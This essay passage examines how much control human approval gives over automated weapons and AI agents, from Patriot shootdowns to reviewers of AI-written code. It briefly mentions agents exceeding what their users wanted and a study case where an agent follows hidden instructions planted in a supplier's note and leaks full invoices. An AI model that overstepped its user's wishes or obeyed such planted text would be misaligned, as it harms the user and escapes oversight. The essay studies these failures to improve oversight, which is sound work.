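Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 were both Boeing 737 MAX 8s. Their crashes, the second in March 2019, killed 346 people. The pilots were at the controls and didn't depend on a remote link, but they lacked much of the information and some of the means they needed to stop what was happening.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor at a time and did not ask the pilots first. But Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that the pilots would step in if MCAS went wrong, just as the designer of a veto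 window assumes that someone will object to a bad action.

Pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS, according to a presentation published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. Boeing also followed American guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' account of the Indonesian investigators' final report, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

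*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, explains why Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem was weak. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the broken sensor that would cause the movement. It expected pilots to notice the turning trim wheel, the heavier controls and the falling nose. In the real flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies was real.

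The pilots could counter MCAS in two ways. They could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They could also stop MCAS for good with a pair of cutout switches, but these disconnected the pilots' electric control of the stabiliser too. They then had to move it by turning a wheel by hand, which can be extremely hard at high speed.

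| Flight | Error in the left sensor | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements with the wheel switches, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then used the cutout switches; later apparently switched the power back on | Crashed |

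The first flight in the table is evidence that a refusal could work. On flight 610, the crew had to keep using a control that worked for five seconds at a time. If a crew has a 95% chance of fully countering each movement, its chance of countering 20 in a row is 36%. AirlineRatings notes that Boeing had not looked at repeated activations.

The Ethiopian crew probably had better information, because Boeing and American regulators had issued instructions after the first crash. They discussed and used the cutout switches, but the nose was still too low and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed the stabiliser moving briefly twice under electric power, which suggests that someone had switched the power back on to raise the nose. This also reactivated MCAS, which acted again five seconds later.

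Limited access only partly explains the Lion Air crash. AIN's *Lion Air Crash Report Cites Failures by Boeing, FAA, and Crew* (2019) lists poor coordination between the pilots and maintenance lapses among nine contributing factors. The NTSB criticised the assumption that ordinary crews would respond in a certain way, since three different crews had failed to do so. Its chairman stressed that it did not analyse the pilots' actions.

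A person may also have a working control but no authority to use it. When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in 1988, the neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into a pipeline the two shared. By most accounts, Claymore's manager could have stopped the flow but lacked permission from the company's control centre on shore. An engineer who has a stop button but must call a director before pressing it is in a similar position, and any estimate of how quickly the engineer can refuse should include the time that call takes.

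### Does limited access call for more autonomy?

Limited access could also be a reason to let a system act without permission, because a system that has to wait for a person it can't reach may fail. A Mars lander that waited for permission would crash. If an attack drone gave up when it lost its signal, the enemy could defeat it with a radio transmitter. An ordinary drone that loses contact with its pilot may hit something by accident. When a country is fighting a larger invader, drone failures like these lead to deaths. The media scholar Andrew Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible".

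This is a good argument for terminal guidance. A pilot who approves an attack on a particular vehicle wants the drone to hit that vehicle, and software that keeps it on course under jamming makes the approval more effective, although the pilot loses a few seconds in which to withdraw it. The argument is much weaker for software that selects the target, because it replaces the person's judgement about what to attack.

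Some drones keep the link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect, as Euromaidan Press notes. CSIS points out that the cable adds weight and reduces both the explosive load and the flight time. Satellites can also provide the link, but a commander who relies on someone else's network can lose access to every drone at once. Russia fitted Starlink terminals to many of its drones until the operator, SpaceX, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. According to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), this soon reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines.

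Where no link is possible, people can restrict the mission's area, flight time and kinds of target, or decide not to send the system at all. Perseverance could safely land itself largely because NASA had chosen the site and nobody on Mars could be hurt. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia navigated in a broadly similar way, using stored images of the terrain, but their operators sent them to a petrol station in a city. A drone that could recognise only warships and was sent far out to sea would need much less supervision.

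An army that keeps such drones out of towns gives up attacks on military targets there, and defenders of greater autonomy can fairly say that the other side may not accept the same limits. This military disadvantage is a reason to weigh the restriction against the expected harm to civilians, but it doesn't show that the drones can tell civilians from soldiers.

A restriction also has to hold when nobody can enforce it by radio. If CSIS is right that the seven V2Us left their planned route on their own, programming the route into their software was not enough to restrict them. The targeting software could less easily override a separate device that disarms the warhead after a fixed time, or a battery too small to carry the drone to the nearest town.

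## Air defence: a case where all three conditions meet

Air-defence crews may have less than a minute to decide whether an object on a screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft. They often can't check the object themselves, and one order may be enough to start a launch. Armed forces have used highly automated air defences since the 1980s. The inquiries into their worst mistakes are some of the best evidence on how much control a person's permission provides when a weapon can fire by itself.

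### How an engagement runs

An air-defence computer identifies an object partly by comparing its speed, height and path with those of known threats. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), sending a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. A missing reply is weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft and the system may be using different codes. The system's next step depends on its operating mode.

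| Mode | What the system does | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Choose a target and order the launch |
| Semi-automatic | Classifies the object and prepares the shot | Approve or refuse the launch |
| Automatic | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Stop the launch, if there is time |

Patriot has only the semi-automatic and automatic modes. Its operators can abort an interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The point of no return may therefore come slightly after launch.

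Aegis, the radar and computer system on American cruisers and destroyers, can work in all three ways. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how a ship's crew writes rules beforehand about which objects Aegis may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out by itself. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without further orders.

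Suppose a missile flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second. The ship's radar can't detect it until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 27 kilometres away, which gives the crew 90 seconds before it hits. Phalanx is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres, so it can engage the missile only in the last five seconds, which is too short for anyone to usefully answer a permission request.

### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

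Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be near such an engagement, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its rules were too "brittle" for this, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

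Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time to control each step by hand. According to Hawley, the Army came home trusting it far too much. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly at them, and the aircraft did not answer their identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

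The board found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad, meant to cover missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was in the air. They also hadn't loaded the codes for one kind of IFF. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that gave its crew no warning.

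The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile but doesn't say which mode the battery was in. Hawley's account suggests it was in automatic mode. In either mode, the crew had the time and the ability to prevent the launch, but nothing on their screen distinguished a friendly aircraft with a transponder that wasn't working from a missile. In the formula for causal weight, t and o may have been high, but h − f was close to zero.

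Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board concluded that the system would likely have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting is dangerous if the object really is a missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

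### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Crews kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, a person now had to permit a launch first, where previously operators could only veto one in the time available.

Eleven days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile, and the interceptor hit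 a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The tactical director therefore consented without meaning to. The coupling was so tight that an order to prepare became an order to fire, and the interceptor then attacked something other than what the system had reported. Even if he had deliberately approved the launch, he would have approved an attack on a missile that didn't exist.

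Accounts differ on who was at fault. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The official summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the training fell short of the written procedures.

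### What changed after 2003

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get authorisation in time, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the war. By luck, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

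The Army added oversight to the chain of command and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training by much, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the way crews operated Patriot "largely automatic". It recommended giving crews more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

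### Iran Air 655: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The data from the ship's Aegis system were accurate, whereas Patriot's computers had misclassified what they detected. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

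The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs how long the crew had.

| Event | Time before the decision to fire |
|---|---|
| The ship detects the aircraft | 7 minutes 5 seconds |
| The captain hears of a possible threat | About 4 minutes |
| The captain decides to hold fire for the moment | About 3 minutes |
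| A crew member first reports a descent | 20–30 seconds |

The mistake began when an operator picked up a military IFF code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. He hadn't moved his equipment's search area to keep pace with the airliner. The crew labelled the contact an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the label.

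The man who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as the explanation, in which someone under stress rejects data that don't fit what they expect. The captain's adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the report on. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his guns had jammed. The large screens he relied on couldn't show altitude as it changed.

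The investigators' superiors disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and hadn't answered repeated warnings. Both considered the decision reasonable given what the captain had heard.

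The crew's error doesn't show that Aegis would have done better without them. Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types, and Crowe noted that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". An automatic system with the wrong rules might have fired too. The failure was in the captain's access to his own ship's information. The correct altitude was available a few steps away, but he could get it only through people who had already made up their minds.

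The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, much like keeping Patriot's launchers on standby. This kind of hold leaves the decision to fire with a person, provided everyone understands what will happen when someone lifts it.

### A catalogue of 28 systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems from around the world. They also studied in detail how people and machines worked together in four systems that had shot down aircraft by mistake. Besides Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns, their cases were Malaysia Airlines flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, shot down near Tehran in 2020.

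They conclude that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The Patriot crews fit this description. They had little to do until the alarm came, and then had about a minute to work out whether the computer was wrong, relying mostly on information from the computer itself.

Bode and Watts argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand the situation around them, how the system chooses targets and where it is weak. Operators must also be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of simply trusting them. Bode and Watts want international law to require all of this.

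A qualitative catalogue can show which functions designers have automated and whether systems from different countries share features. Readers can't use it to work out how often crews make mistakes, because it doesn't count the engagements that went well or the launches that somebody rightly stopped. Bode and Watts chose their four systems because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how control can fail, but not that automation makes failure more likely.

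People also shoot down friendly aircraft when automation plays little part. Three American F-15Es were lost to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to test comparable crews on the same simulated traffic with the system in different modes, and count both the friendly aircraft they hit and the incoming missiles they failed to intercept.

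Bode and Watts also claim that states have come to accept a reduced human role as normal without openly deciding to. The catalogue is weaker evidence for this, since armed forces may use a system while thinking its operators have too little control. The Defense Science Board thought this was true of Patriot. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes by militaries but see no fundamental rethinking, and Hawley's account of the years after 2003 mostly supports them.

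### The case for automatic defence

The main argument for automatic defence is that people under attack can be killed while the system waits for human consent. Fortune (2024) reports that attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels have sometimes left American sailors just seconds to decide. When many missiles arrive together, a crew that has a minute to decide about the first may have no time to decide about the tenth. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that mass missile attacks require a high level of automation, and he warns that the defence could fail if operators intervene too much.

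Automatic defence can also work very well. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Defenders add that the targets are usually objects. Shooting down a missile is less troubling than attacking a person because nobody is aboard, and firing at a false track would normally just waste an interceptor. But a rule limiting fire to objects protects people only as well as the system identifies its targets. Patriot's computers classified both of the crewed aircraft it shot down in 2003 as missiles.

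Finally, the human decision may be to switch the mode on. A commander who knows the threat, the air traffic and the system's weaknesses authorises automatic fire in advance, judging it acceptable in a certain area for a certain time. This is a good argument when missiles are incoming and no other aircraft are nearby.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign in Iraq in 2003, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so the two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. Even a tiny rate of error matters when real threats are rare, as with false alarms of nuclear attack.

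How long the system stays in automatic mode matters just as much. Suppose a friendly aircraft crosses a battery's area every two minutes, and the system mistakes one in 20,000 for a missile and fires.

| Time in automatic mode | Friendly aircraft passing | Chance of firing on at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 0.025% |
| 1 day | 720 | 3.5% |
| 30 days | 21,600 | 66% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody vetoes a launch. Operators would stop some mistaken launches, but long watches make them worse at it. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

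Missiles may come with little warning, so a crew that waits to switch on automatic mode may be too late. This is a serious objection to waiting where the enemy is close. Commanders there could leave the mode on only for objects with the steep, fast path of a ballistic missile, and require consent for anything that might be an aircraft. This would probably have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

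Switching the mode on is therefore a real decision when a commander limits it to a period and an area and reviews it as the traffic changes. If crews leave it on for weeks because it is the normal setting, the original decision has less and less to do with what the weapon shoots at.

### The USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation attributed the decision to shoot to the ship's captain and found it wrong given all the information available to him.

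The *Gettysburg*'s identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing repeatedly, and operators who had just come on shift didn't know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the network that shares aircraft positions between ships and jets had also been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes.

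The captain's decision controlled what the ship did, but he based it on a false picture, which a stricter approval procedure would not have corrected. Attempts by others to stop the firing also came too late. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, and the two launches were about a minute apart.

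The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

### Drone swarms and orbital interceptors

Attack drones are much slower than missiles. A propeller drone flying at 180 km/h takes 200 seconds to cover ten kilometres, long enough for a person to look at it carefully. But if 40 come at once, one operator has only five seconds for each. Commanders will be tempted to let the operator approve the whole group at once. This saves time but couples the 40 engagements, because they all depend on one judgement. A helicopter that strays among the drones could then become a target without anyone having considered it. The operator could reduce that risk by limiting the approval to objects of a certain size, speed and height within a marked area.

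Defence against long-range missiles may leave even less time. Golden Dome, the American missile-defence programme that President Trump announced in 2025, includes plans for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles while their engines are still burning. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach it, 15 seconds remain to decide whether to fire. These figures are illustrative. With more interceptors in orbit, one would probably be closer and need less time to reach the missile.

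Congress considered this problem in the 1980s, during an earlier plan for space-based defences. Hawley cites a law barring agencies from developing command systems that would let such defences fire at missiles in this phase without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The wording leaves open whether someone must approve each launch or may approve launches in advance by switching the system on.

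Advance approval is easier to justify here than it was for Patriot over Iraq, because no ordinary aircraft climbs like an intercontinental missile. But rockets carrying satellites or astronauts do, and shooting one down could kill its crew or start a crisis with a nuclear-armed state. Governments could lower that risk by announcing launches beforehand, so the people supervising the system can exclude those rockets before the 15 seconds begin.

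## Volume, habit and deference: when there is time but little scrutiny

A person can have enough time, a working control and the facts they need, and still approve nearly every request without looking closely. A refusal would still work, so speed, coupling and access are not the problem. The low term in the formula for causal weight is h − f, the share of bad requests the person refuses minus the share of good requests they refuse.

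### Why people stop looking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert.

Amoroso and colleagues offer several explanations for why people defer to machines. The machine's recommendation is easy to see, but finding reasons against it takes effort. The recommendation also anchors people's later judgements, which tend to stay close to the first answer they see. A person who wrongly overrules the machine may take the blame, whereas someone who follows a bad recommendation can blame the machine.

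Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often it recurs. Most people who click through cookie notices do so because they have seen so many that they no longer read them, not because they especially trust the websites. A reviewer can stop reading permission requests in the same way, even from a system they distrust.

Pressure for output comes from the organisation. A reviewer may doubt a request but approve it anyway because a manager counts completed cases. Training might reduce automation bias, and fewer requests might reduce habituation, but neither will help much if the manager keeps rewarding speed.

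### How volume shortens each review

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for permission requests. If 40 arrive, each can have nine minutes. If 1,080 arrive, each can have only 20 seconds, even though none is urgent. This is one way an organisation creates time pressure that the task doesn't impose.

A heavy workload can therefore delay answers, as in the earlier queueing example, or make them worse. If reviewers keep up by hurrying, a manager who monitors only response times won't notice the drop in quality.

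When bad requests are rare, reviewers also get little practice at refusing them. If one request in 1,000 is bad and a reviewer handles 50 a day, she will see a bad one about every 20 working days. Almost every check will confirm that the machine was right, so she may reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Many software projects have a consent gate. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to the code, known as a pull request, and a person reviews it before it becomes part of the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people become more lenient towards agents as they review more of their work. They used about seven months of 2025 records from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and selected the 400 people who had each reviewed agents' proposals at least ten times. This gave them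 11,429 reviews.

They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten groups, from the earliest to the latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the change or asking for another version. The number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) approved more often, while 28% approved less often.

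The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second. This includes time the proposal spent waiting, so the increase may reflect a longer queue rather than slower reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three possible explanations: reviewers learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, they approved more to clear a growing backlog, or they became habituated and inspected the code less. Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most.

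This evidence is weaker than it seems. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something wrong, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line. The code may well have improved, since developers updated all four of the main agents during 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of its quality.

Some evidence counts against this explanation, but none of it is decisive. The typical proposal didn't get smaller, though code can improve without getting shorter. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but both increase together for any one reviewer, so they are hard to separate. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the rise wasn't due to only one agent improving, but all three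 could have improved.

Reviewers probably did not become more lenient in general, judging by their decisions on human-written code in the same projects. In January, they approved agents' proposals less often than people's (31% against 38%). By June, they approved agents' proposals about ten points more often, while approval of human code had fallen. But improvements in the agents' code would produce the same pattern.

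The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers came to treat agents' code differently, but much weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so. Even in the latest tenth, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, so most of these reviewers were not rubber-stamping.

### How often users approve an agent's commands

Users approve a much larger share of requests when an agent asks about one command at a time. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, put the approval rate at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had also written rules that allowed some commands automatically,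 and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to say no. They may have reviewed plans more carefully because a plan describes a whole task. But plans may also need changing more often than commands do, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users ignored the commands.

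Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

About 17% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This difference is consistent with habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

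The experiment measured h, but Anthropic doesn't report f, the share of harmless commands that the testers refused. If f was 3%, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests, then h − f was about 0.11 overall and about 0.02 after 50 requests. The testers' answers would then have had almost no causal weight by the end of a long session, even though every refusal would have blocked the command.

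An automated check, which uses a separate AI model to examine each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed. In August, Anthropic made this check the default for individual and team subscribers, replacing most permission requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and the testers had little reason to protect a project that wasn't theirs. The check also did worse on real cases, where an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is more realistic if people see only those requests.

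### What a better request can change

A reviewer may also approve a bad request because the prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

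In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used cases like this to compare four ways of presenting a request. They assigned 20 volunteers to each, and every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, making 960 decisions in total. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time | h − f |
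|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 0.37 |
| The exact action, file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 0.47 |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 0.55 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 0.62 |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learned from the consequence statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions, which the statement didn't cover.

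Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each design.

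Better requests also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, someone with 200 requests a day would spend about 54 minutes reading short descriptions, or 111 minutes reading consequence statements. If an organisation improves its requests without reducing their number, people may stop reading them.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but one likely reason for the higher rate is that reviewing was the volunteers' only job and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, but their experiment doesn't test that.

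### Do military users defer to AI?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people rely on it more.

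Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

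The researchers also report that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials in both groups. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total in which an AI gave advice on the easier pictures, so the figure seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

The results suggest that military training can reduce automation bias, though the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

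Both experiments may understate how much people defer to a system they use every day. The participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a permission request starts with the machine's proposal. They also judged only ten aircraft each, with an AI that was wrong about half the time, so they could not get used to it being right. An earlier review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

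### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried approval in war comes from anonymous testimony. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the passage Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source said that the people approving targets often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male.

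Later accounts sometimes present this as a general practice. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* refers to "intelligence officers" who spent 20 seconds on each strike, but the original passage gives one person's estimate of their own habits.

The Israeli military maintains that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Conversation quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the relevant definitions under international law. The statement describes a duty, which some analysts could still have carried out in a few seconds.

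Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. This may be partly compatible with the testimony of +972's sources, who also said that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. If so, the short reviews resulted largely from policy and less from automation bias in individual officers.

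If the 20-second account is accurate, the officer's approval had very little causal weight. Amoroso and colleagues, relying on the same investigation, put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. Checking only that a target is male could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a militant from a male civilian. For men, h − f would therefore be zero, however carefully the officer checked.

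### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The pace of strikes is better documented for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked at the same time and planners could have prepared targets well before the war.

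American forces used the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to attack. Reports differ on whether AI also proposed the targets. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

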